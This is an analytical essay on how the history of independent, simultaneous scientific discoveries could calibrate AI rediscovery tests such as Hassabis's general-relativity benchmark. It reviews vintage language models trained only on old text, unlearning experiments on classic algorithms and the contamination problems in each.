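# Calibrating scientific rediscovery tests for AI with the history of simultaneous discovery

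## What a rediscovery test is and why it needs calibrating

Speaking at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the test he would use for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all human cognitive abilities. Developers would train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he thought that AI systems at the time could not do this and that success was still a few years away.

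This is an example of a rediscovery test, which checks whether an AI system can reach a known finding, called the target, that the testers have withheld from it. Such tests are attractive because testers can check the result against a known answer. If a system proposes a new theory of gravity today, physicists may need decades to find out whether it is right, but they can compare a proposed version of general relativity with a textbook in an afternoon.

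Some discoveries were almost within reach of any specialist who had kept up with the literature, while others seem to have depended on one person. A pass on a rediscovery test doesn't distinguish between the two, which makes the result hard to interpret. Calibrating the test means estimating, for each target, how far the finding already followed from what people knew. One source of evidence is the historical record of findings that several people made independently.

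### Earlier versions of the proposal

Hassabis had proposed the idea before. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that his test was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo, 2025). He added that solving a mathematical conjecture would not be enough; the system should be able to propose one worth solving. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between Hassabis and a Google colleague, includes the same test with a cutoff of 1910. Hassabis's verdict on the systems of the time was "the answer is clearly no".

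These dates make for different tests. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion without gravity, in 1905. In 1907 he published the idea that started him toward general relativity, which was that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he calculated a first figure for how far the Sun should bend starlight, which was too small. A system given everything up to the end of 1911 would start from all of this, while one given only the physics of 1900 would have to find special relativity on the way to general relativity.

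Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed a related test in March 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he argued that the hardest tests for AI, which consist of difficult questions with clear, closed answers, reward the ideal student, whereas breakthroughs come from people who ask what nobody else has thought or dared to ask. In a postscript, he suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know yet, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. This version works with an ordinary model, without reconstructing what was known in the past, as long as the discovery is newer than the model's training data. Wolf is looking for good questions, while Hassabis wants the finished theory.

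The most detailed version, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025), predates both. It dates from January 2025 and proposes a full procedure for testing systems that might develop superintelligence, meaning intelligence beyond the human level. A two-page version, also titled *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026, with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone as additional authors. By then independent researchers were trying the idea out. A report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*) describes two of their models, one (Machina Mirabilis) trained on text from before 1900 and another on text up to 1930.

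### How a language model comes to know things

Most of these proposals concern language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. During pretraining, developers run it through an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model acquires most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. During post-training, developers then train it further on sample answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and works through problems instead of just continuing a text.

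The knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered the training data. Later knowledge can still reach the model, which is called contamination. In direct leakage, text from after the cutoff gets into the training data, such as a 1950 preface in an edition of a book from 1890. Indirect contamination comes by another route, such as the wording of the test questions or the use of a modern model in post-training.

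### The Einstein Test, step by step

Benrimoh and colleagues restrict their targets to what they call creative and disruptive insights. The concepts must have been absent "in an appreciable form" from everything written before, and must have changed human affairs afterwards. They exclude chance discoveries such as penicillin and products of exhaustive search, among which they count the periodic table. They prefer physics and mathematics because experts in those fields can check whether two differently worded theories are equivalent. The 2025 procedure has six steps.

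1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts in the relevant science, in the history of science and in AI checks it for anything that would favour a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the target. The system has to cope without special tuning for it.
3. The committee provides a curated dataset of everything available before the discovery and screens out anything later. It may add real or simulated sensory data, because human scientists do not learn from documents alone.
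4. The system trains on this data while the committee watches for a "guiding hand" towards the solution. The data stays available, so that the system can retrain itself during the test.
5. The system receives questions that were open at the time. Historians of science help to reconstruct what the discoverers were asking before they knew what they would find. The wording should not even suggest that an answer exists.
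6. A separate team acts as research assistants. When the system requests the result of an experiment, the team supplies it if the techniques of the period would have allowed the experiment. Otherwise the system must first invent the missing technique. The team may refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery required.

The run ends when the system announces, rightly or wrongly, that it has succeeded, or that it cannot solve the problem. Benrimoh and colleagues think the system must be able to give up because otherwise it might never stop. They would also limit time, computing power and experiments, depending on the target. To pass, the system must produce ideas that are formally equivalent to the historical theory or encompass it, but it may use a different route, notation or set of analogies.

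The design is careful, but step 5 is harder than it looks. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of a moving clock. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and physicists first confirmed it by experiment in 1938. It is a consequence of the theory, so the question gives the system part of the answer.

The same target shows why the pass mark is also hard to set. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published, in nearly final form, the equations that convert one observer's measurements of space and time into those of another observer in motion. They are the mathematical core of special relativity, though Lorentz took them to describe motion through an invisible medium, the ether. Any dataset that fairly represented physics before Einstein's paper would include them. A system that tidied up Lorentz's equations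 would match Einstein's predictions but miss his claim that physics can do without the ether. The committee would have to decide before the run whether that counts as a pass, and its decision would change how much the system has to discover.

### The calibration problem

Benrimoh and colleagues give two examples of the kind of insight they mean, crediting relativity to Einstein and calculus to Newton and Leibniz. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus separately, which is evidence about how close it was to the mathematics of the late seventeenth century, but the protocol doesn't use this evidence. Benrimoh and colleagues write that achieving one target would be remarkable and achieving five or ten extraordinary, which treats the targets as roughly equal units.

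Natural selection shows the problem more plainly. Charles Darwin had worked out the theory by the early 1840s but had not published it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, sent him an essay containing essentially the same theory. Both men had travelled widely and seen how species vary from place to place, and both had read Thomas Malthus on populations outgrowing their food supply. If an AI system with the literature of 1857 proposed natural selection, that would be impressive, but the fact that two people combined these observations and ideas independently is good reason to think a gifted naturalist of the time could do the same.

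No one is known to have discovered general relativity independently of Einstein, as Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Other physicists were working on gravity at the time, including Gunnar Nordström, who arrived at a different theory. The mathematician David Hilbert reached field equations for gravity in November 1915, at almost the same time as Einstein, but he was building on Einstein's unfinished theory, which he had heard Einstein lecture on that summer. An AI system that reached general relativity from the physics of 1911 would therefore have done something that only Einstein is known to have done unaided.

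Researchers who study scientific discovery usually call a finding a multiple if two or more people or groups made it independently, and a singleton if only one is known to have made it. The sociologist Robert Merton held that multiples are the normal case in science, which would mean that it is singletons that need explaining.

A pass on a distant target can be much stronger evidence of a system's ability than a pass on a near one. Suppose a system is either modest or strong. A modest system can only put together what well-read specialists of the day were close to putting together themselves, while a strong one can go well beyond them. To use invented numbers, say that on a near target, such as natural selection, the modest system passes 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. An observer who starts with even odds between the two and sees a pass should then be only 60% confident that the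 system is strong, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the modest system passes 2% of the time on a distant target and the strong one 30%, an observer who starts with the same even odds should be about 94% confident after a pass, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02) ≈ 0.94.

Failing the near target is more informative than failing the distant one. It should lower the observer's estimate to 20%, while failing the distant target should lower it only to about 42%, since even strong systems usually fail that one. So you can learn a lot from a test made up of distant targets if a system passes, but rather little if it fails. This all depends on knowing which targets are near and which are distant, and nobody has a table of that.

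The historical record helps fill the gap. A multiple is fairly good evidence that a finding was within reach, but a singleton is much weaker evidence that it was not, because publication usually prevents later independent discovery. Once Einstein's theory was in print, nobody could discover it independently, so we have no record of who might otherwise have found it in 1925.

### Three questions in one

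Discussions of rediscovery tests often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether the knowledge was really withheld depends on the training data and the test materials, so historical evidence can't settle it. An ordinary present-day model playing a physicist in 1911 still has general relativity in its training data. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead turns landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology and tests whether modern models can reconstruct the solutions. Removing the familiar words makes recitation harder, but the knowledge is still in the model.

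The difficulty of the target depends on the state of knowledge at the cutoff and would be the same if AI did not exist. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a theory of creativity as data compression cannot account for general relativity, because the observations were too scarce. The argument has some merit, since the best-known clue was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. But it concerns only one way of reaching the theory, and leaves open how close other physicists were to reaching it through thought experiments or the mathematics of curved space.

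The proposals differ on what ability a pass would reveal. Hassabis would take rediscovering general relativity as a sign of AGI, Benrimoh and colleagues would take a pass as a strong indication that superintelligence is possible, and Wolf wants to test for the capacity to question received ideas. Even with a clean dataset and a distant target, a pass would not automatically support these conclusions. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could draw on all the recorded knowledge of a period, which no human could process. It might therefore succeed by connecting two papers that no single scientist had read, which is a different talent from Einstein's. They are also cautious about interpreting a failure, because an earlier period may have left too little text to train a capable system, however capable the same design might be when trained on today's text.

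## Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to withhold a finding from a language model is to train one from scratch only on text from before the finding. Researchers call the result a vintage model, a name that *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits to the AI researcher Owain Evans. About half a dozen such models came out in 2025 and 2026, most from single researchers or small teams. They come closest to what Hassabis proposed, but all are much weaker than the models people use today, which limits what anyone can learn from their failures.

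### Building a vintage model

All the training text comes from paper documents, such as old books and newspapers, which libraries scan and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts to text. For talkie, a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, Levine and colleagues gathered books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American copyright on older works had expired. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took almost 98% of the text for their model, TypewriterLM, from books in Harvard's library and added smaller collections such as parliamentary debates, trial records and papers of the Royal Society.

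The builders then have to remove anything too recent. Catalogue dates help, but many are wrong or ambiguous. The team behind another model, Ranke-4B, drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible. Levine and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot documents containing sequences of words that don't belong in the period. Luo and colleagues strip out library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. Some later text still gets through these filters.

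Pretraining works as it does for any language model. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Luo and colleagues derived their list of tokens from the old text because a ready-made list would reflect modern vocabulary.

A base model, which has had no post-training, may respond to a question with more questions. Developers normally fix this by training the model on sample answers, but those would introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues instead made their first set of questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They used a modern model for the later rounds.

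Luo and colleagues are stricter, allowing each answer in their training set to use only words from a particular passage from the period, plus a short list of function words like "the". A program discards any answer that breaks this rule. They then trained a copy of their 1913 model to write a suitable question for each answer, which gave them 287,860 question-answer pairs.

This last stage can matter as much as the choice of text. Luo and colleagues quizzed several vintage models about historical events from before their cutoffs, counting an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate detail. The base version of talkie answered 2.9% of the questions correctly, and the version trained to answer questions answered 34.5% correctly. The base model presumably already had most of that knowledge but could not produce it on request. A rediscovery test given to a base model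 may therefore measure little more than the model's inability to answer questions.

### Machina Mirabilis

In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), independent researcher Michael Hla tested whether a model that knew only nineteenth-century physics could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He pretrained a 3.3-billion-parameter model, which he calls GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He then continued with some 290 million tokens of physics writing from the period, to give it more physics than general books contain. Next he trained it to answer questions, and finally he used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

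Hla set four targets:

- energy quanta, which Max Planck introduced in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot bodies;
- light quanta, which Einstein proposed in 1905 and used to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal;
- special relativity;
- general relativity.

Each question describes an experiment, lists the observations and sets out the relevant assumptions of classical physics, one of which must fail. In the photoelectric effect, brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones, which contradicts the assumption that light delivers its energy continuously, as a wave. Philipp Lenard reported this observation in 1902, so a model trained on text up to 1900 can learn of it only from the question. Working out which assumption fails is still hard, but it is easier than noticing the problem unprompted.

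Some of the model's answers sound close to correct. 张 reports that the model, when asked about the photoelectric effect, once wrote that light breaks up into a great number of independent pulses. Hla also describes answers in which light consisted of definite quantities of energy, and one suggesting that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, as Einstein proposed in 1907. But the model mostly failed. It produced plausible prose about physics that, according to 张, imitated the old texts without a grasp of how the phenomena were connected. Hla thinks the model was too small for meaningful reasoning and speaks only of glimpses of intuition.

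Even the model's apparent glimpses of later physics need careful interpretation. In 1897, two years after X-rays were discovered, the physicist George Stokes explained them as a vast succession of independent pulses in the ether. The model's answer about light is so similar that it may simply be Stokes's theory applied to a different kind of radiation. Applying the theory this way would be sensible, but Stokes's pulses were still waves. Einstein proposed that light of a given frequency carries energy in fixed portions proportional to that frequency, which explains why a dim violet light can release electrons when a bright red one cannot. An answer without that relation lacks the part of Einstein's proposal needed to make predictions.

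The gravity answer has a similar weakness. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. The conclusion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent just states what the thought experiment illustrates, and Einstein needed another eight years to develop that idea into a theory.

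In one of Hla's checks, the base model preferred classical terms to those of the new physics, as a model of 1900 should. The preference would probably be weaker if the corpus contained many modern textbooks, so the result is some evidence against contamination. It also suggests that the questions and the later training did much to move the model away from the classical picture.

Two details in Hla's published model cards, the technical descriptions that accompany each version, affect the results. He made at least eleven numbered versions with reinforcement learning, and the card for one, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists a physics score of 0.58, without a scale, from the point in training where the score peaked. Choosing that point by the same score that is reported makes a model look somewhat better than it is. This version can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the question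 and all of its reasoning must fit in roughly 1,500 words.

The second detail is the cutoff date. Hla built his physics models on the version described in the card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. According to that card, the version's extra physics training used texts from before 1905, not 1900, and Planck's energy quanta date from those five years. Hla's sister model, *GPT-1905*, openly uses the later date. It is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, and according to its card, its knowledge includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons. For such a model, the later cutoff can change three of the four questions, because energy quanta are no longer there to be rediscovered, and light quanta and special relativity are both much closer to existing physics than they were in 1900.

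### talkie

Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, built talkie with Nick Levine and David Duvenaud, and it came out in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, four times as many as Hla's model, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, twelve times as much text as Hla's.

Levine and colleagues compare talkie with a second model, which they call its modern twin. It has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on present-day web pages. The comparison shows how much of talkie's weakness comes from old text and how much is common to any model of its size. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and simple numerical work. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad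 scans and the choice of subjects in old books account for the rest of the gap.

#### How surprising is the future?

Levine and colleagues also measured how talkie reacts to events after 1930. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and computed the surprisal of each, meaning how improbable the model found the text. A language model gives a probability to every next token, and surprisal adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Dividing by the length of the text gives bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter:

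surprisal per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of bytes

A small difference in bits per byte makes a large difference in probability. In an invented example, one 100-byte description scores 1.2 bits per byte and another of the same length scores 1.4. The totals are 120 and 140 bits, so the model assigns the second text a probability 2²⁰, or about a million, times lower.

Average surprisal rose after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise on several vintage models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and found the same general rise. Surprisal stayed roughly flat across the centuries for Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, so the vintage models do seem to lack the later knowledge. Their surprisal began to rise slightly before the cutoff, which makes sense because many of the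 books about a given year appear later.

Much of the curve may reflect new vocabulary rather than how foreseeable each decade was. Names like NASA and Apollo 11 would add many bits to talkie's surprisal on a description of the Moon landing, whether or not anyone in 1930 could have expected people to reach the Moon. The same would be true of a scientific finding described in the terms its discoverers coined for it.

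#### Learning to program

The closest thing to a rediscovery test in the announcement involves programming. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so talkie's training text should contain nothing about code. Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval, a standard set of small Python programming tasks, to matched pairs of vintage and modern models. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and allowed it 100 attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt worked.

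The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus.

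Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but given 100 attempts, a model that mostly copies what it sees and occasionally changes a character would also find the solution eventually. It would help to know how many of the 100 attempts made that change and how many made a useless one. The test also measures learning from examples rather than discovery, since the model was shown working Python.

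#### The promised successor

In the announcement, Levine and colleagues suggested testing whether a model could arrive at inventions from after the cutoff, such as those described in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on dry photocopying. They did not report trying this. They said they were training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026.

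The larger model planned for the summer had apparently not appeared by September. In the middle of that month, the website of Levine and colleagues still listed it as planned, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind. Nobody seems to have published scores for any version of talkie on the helicopter, the photocopier or other later inventions. According to 张, the team wanted the model to predict later science but had trouble with misdated and badly scanned sources.

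### Two models that stop before the First World War

TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B are better suited to Hassabis's test, at least in the dates of their training text. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues trained it on about two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens each, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. It could be useful for calibration because researchers could put the same question to each model and find the earliest cutoff at which it can be answered.

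A cutoff of 1913 allows a model to train on much of the groundwork for general relativity. This includes Einstein's work of 1907 and 1911 and the theory he published in 1913 with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, which had much of the final mathematics but the wrong field equations. TypewriterLM was probably trained on little of this work, because its corpus is in English and comes overwhelmingly from library books, while Einstein was publishing in German journals.

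### Why vintage models are weak

Hla reports scores on CORE, a set of 22 tests scaled so that guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1. The model trained on text from before 1900 scored 0.140, and the one trained on modern text scored 0.260. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scores 0.2565, according to *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026). Vergnes's own model, which is only slightly larger than Hla's but was trained on three times as many tokens, scored 0.384 and cost $998 to train.

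Luo and colleagues tested several base models on multiple-choice questions from ARC and HellaSwag. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
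| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | modern | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The model Hla asked to find relativity does no better than chance on difficult science questions for schoolchildren. Even talkie, the strongest of the vintage models here, scores about the same as a much smaller 2019 model on HellaSwag and well below Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on every benchmark.

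One reason is the amount of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as talkie had. The supply of text from before 1931 is fixed, and an earlier cutoff reduces it further, but much of that text is still unused. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022.

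But quantity can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 was trained on only about 40 gigabytes of web text (roughly 10 billion tokens), though probably for many passes. Hla's model had twice as much text and twice as many parameters, but its CORE score was little more than half of GPT-2's.

Scanning errors greatly reduce the performance of models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same texts and averaged the results over 63 tests. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the raw output of conventional OCR software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, so they are building their own transcription software.

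OCR damage is probably worse than average in physics texts, because conventional OCR handles equations badly. Luo and colleagues also discard fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters, since these are usually scanning errors, but such a filter could also remove a page of tensor calculus. Papers of the Royal Society make up just 0.13% of their corpus. A model's training data could therefore include millions of pages from before 1913 but almost none of the mathematics that Einstein used.

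The cutoff can also give a misleading idea of how old most of a model's training text is. Most of the text used to train TypewriterLM dates from the nineteenth century, so a typical page is decades older than 1913. The models also do not reliably distinguish one decade from another. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. A model with a 1913 cutoff might well answer a question about the nature of light as a physicist would have in 1860.

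Some of the apparent weakness comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in the prose and setting of an earlier age. Scores rose for the vintage models, from 32.3% to 36.0% for Hla's model and from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM. They fell for the modern models, from 48.2% to 41.2% for GPT-2 XL and from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B. Talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten questions, close to Qwen3-4B's score. Modern benchmarks evidently understate what models learn from old text, at least about everyday life. A rediscovery test in present-day English would put a vintage model at a similar disadvantage.

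### Reading a failure

When a vintage model fails to find general relativity, the most likely explanation is usually something other than the distance of the target. The model may never have learned the physics of its own time. In the quiz on events from before the cutoff, the question-answering version of Hla's model answered 5.6% of the questions fully correctly. A model may also know the physics but be unable to reason with it, or be unable to stay coherent for as long as developing a theory of gravity requires. When Yakura and colleagues had volunteers talk with talkie for a psychology experiment, they used short structured tasks partly because the model has trouble staying coherent in long conversations.

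So Benrimoh and colleagues' caution about periods with little text applies fully here. With only 22 billion tokens of badly scanned Victorian prose to train on, a brilliant design and a mediocre one might each pass only once in a thousand runs, so a failure would not help distinguish between them. Nor would it be evidence that general relativity was a more distant target, because the model would probably have failed on a near one too.

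Researchers could make a failure on general relativity more informative by first giving the model exercises from physics textbooks of the period, reworded so that it cannot recite the answers. If it can't solve those, there is little point in going on. If it can, they could test it on findings that several people made independently soon after the cutoff. If a model managed many of these and still failed on general relativity, we would learn something about general relativity or about the model's limits. No vintage model has yet produced this pattern of results.

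The modern twin can partly explain why the vintage model fails. If the twin fails comparable reasoning puzzles as often, the likely cause is the models' size or design. If it does much better, the cause is the old text. The relativity test itself can't be used for this comparison, because the twin's training text contains the answer many times.

A weak model's successes are also harder to believe. If a model that can only guess at the answers to school science questions produces a sentence about quanta, the explanation is more likely to be a leading question, a lucky sample or a modern page left in the training data than insight. The same sentence from a stronger model would deserve more credit, but the strongest models owe their ability partly to modern text, which a vintage model can't be trained on.

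## Hiding a finding from a modern model

A modern model is a more capable test subject than a vintage one, but its training data usually contains the answer many times. Testers can try to remove the finding from the model, tell the model to ignore it, or disguise it as something else. They can also choose a finding too recent to be in the training data, or invent a world with its own laws. All of these methods leave the model's abilities mostly intact, but most hide less than they seem to.

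### Removing the finding

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Developers mostly study it as a way to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used it for a rediscovery test with 20 targets from computer science. These include Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, and Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large tables of numbers in fewer steps than the obvious method.

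Zhao and colleagues used three small models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma-4-12B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Of the two Qwen versions, only "Thinking" reasons at length before answering. For every algorithm, they trained a separate copy of each model in two stages. First, the copy learned from about 3,000 examples to answer questions about the algorithm with some form of "I don't know". Then it answered more questions, and another model judged its answers and rewarded only readable ones that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers began each answer in this second stage with words claiming to remember the algorithm, so that the model could not rely on an evasive opening. They also included unrelated mathematics and programming in the training to preserve the model's other abilities.

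The test was a programming problem with a time limit that, as far as Zhao and colleagues could tell, only the target algorithm or a close equivalent could meet. The model could run code, submit a program, get comments on its failures from a copy of itself, and try again for up to 20 rounds. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The researchers checked the accepted programs by hand because some had passed the automatic tests with a method that would fail on other inputs.

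| Average success rate over 20 algorithms | Qwen3-4B Thinking | Qwen3-4B Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, no hint | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| After unlearning, no hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| After unlearning, general hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| After unlearning, step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once and never recovered the other nine. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with difficulty ratings from Luogu, a Chinese website for competitive programming. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with easier ratings and none of the six with harder ones. The easier one they missed is the majority vote algorithm, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by reading the list once and remembering only one candidate and a count. It takes a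 few lines of code, and students who have learned the trick find it easy. The ratings therefore don't measure how hard an algorithm was to invent.

The history of the algorithms would be a better yardstick, though it only partly fits the results here. The statistician Jay Kadane is said to have found the algorithm named after him within a minute of hearing the problem at a seminar, and the three models recovered it in 83% to 98% of attempts. Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points of a network with the lowest total edge weight, is a multiple. Vojtěch Jarník published it in 1930, Robert Prim in 1957 and Edsger Dijkstra in 1959. Yet only Gemma recovered it, in 3% of attempts. Either a finding that several people made can still be hard for these models, or the unlearning interfered with their attempts.

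#### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent. They reason that unlearning leaves traces of the algorithm, which can only help, so a model that had never seen the algorithm should do no better. When they questioned the Thinking version of Qwen about Dijkstra's algorithm after unlearning, about 28% of its answers still showed some knowledge of it.

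But the bound holds only if unlearning does no other damage, and it did some. Gemma's average score on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, fell from 82% to 68%, and one copy scored 46%.

The judge's instructions are a bigger problem. Under the instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, a correct account of the central idea counts as a disclosure even if the model presents it as a fresh derivation. So the training penalised the model for working out the algorithm, which the test then asked it to do. Zhao and colleagues point out that they trained on questions about concepts, not on programming tasks, and that the models could still write the algorithms when given detailed hints. That shows the models could carry out an idea once they had it, but not that they were as free to propose it as a model that had never gone through the training. A model that truly didn't know an algorithm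 might recover it more or less often.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that current language models in general have limited ability to invent such algorithms. Results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters can't support that conclusion, because those models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

#### Blocking only the name

In a milder experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing the names of algorithms by setting the probability of the tokens that begin such names to zero. Qwen then produced misspellings such as "Dijsktra", so the researchers blocked those too.

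Success rates fell by 19% to 39% of their original level in the four models tested, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On one algorithm, which finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two, the smaller models' success rates fell from 70% and 93% to zero. Some of the drop may be because the block was crude. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the tokens that Qwen could not use included the single letters "D", "F" and "d", which are common in formulas and code. But general programming and mathematics scores fell by only about 4 and 6 percentage points, against 23 points for the algorithms, so crudeness is unlikely to be the main reason, and the models seem to rely on an algorithm's name to retrieve the method.

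### Where does a finding end?

Removing only the target finding leaves related findings in the model. The copy of Qwen that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm had not unlearned Prim's, which also builds outwards from a starting point by repeatedly adding the nearest point, but defines "nearest" differently.

Before Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment, Yang (2025) had proposed a more thorough approach in *Unlearning as Ablation*. Testers would remove the target result together with its "forget-closure", which consists of all paraphrases of the result, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any longer chain of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it. They would then check the removal by asking indirect questions, looking for traces in the model's internal activity, and seeing whether a little retraining brings the knowledge back. Finally, they would give the model permitted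 axioms and tools, and use a proof checker or a hidden set of program tests to decide whether it had rederived the result. Yang describes pilots in mathematics and algorithms but did not run them.

The difficulty is deciding where the closure stops. The axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that follows from them, so if the closure includes everything that implies the target, it includes the axioms, and the model has nothing left to reason with. One of Yang's own examples runs into a similar problem. The target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which searches a text without going back over letters it has already compared. Yang would remove the algorithm and all explanations of its prerequisites, then ask the model to derive an efficient search method, for instance by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the heart of the algorithm. (This was also one of the nine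 algorithms that the models of Zhao and colleagues never recovered without a hint.)

To hide general relativity from a model, testers would have to remove everything that presupposes the theory, including black holes, the expansion of the universe and the clock corrections in satellite navigation. They should keep the mathematics of curved space, because Bernhard Riemann had laid its foundations in the 1850s and Einstein used it, but modern accounts of that mathematics are full of relativity. Removing too little would leave the answer in the model, while removing too much would deprive it of knowledge Einstein had.

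With a 1911 cutoff, the model may keep whatever people knew that year, and nobody has to judge which ideas support which. Vintage models get this cutoff from their training text, but unlearning removes knowledge topic by topic, so testers would have to sort modern physics by hand.

### Telling the model to forget

The cheapest method is to instruct a model to behave as if it knew nothing after a certain date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested how well GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 follow such an instruction. On direct questions about facts that had changed, a plain instruction worked 65% to 81% of the time. It worked only 39% to 62% of the time on questions that later events affect indirectly. (For example, a model pretending that it is 2019 should expect the Olympic Games to take place in 2020.)

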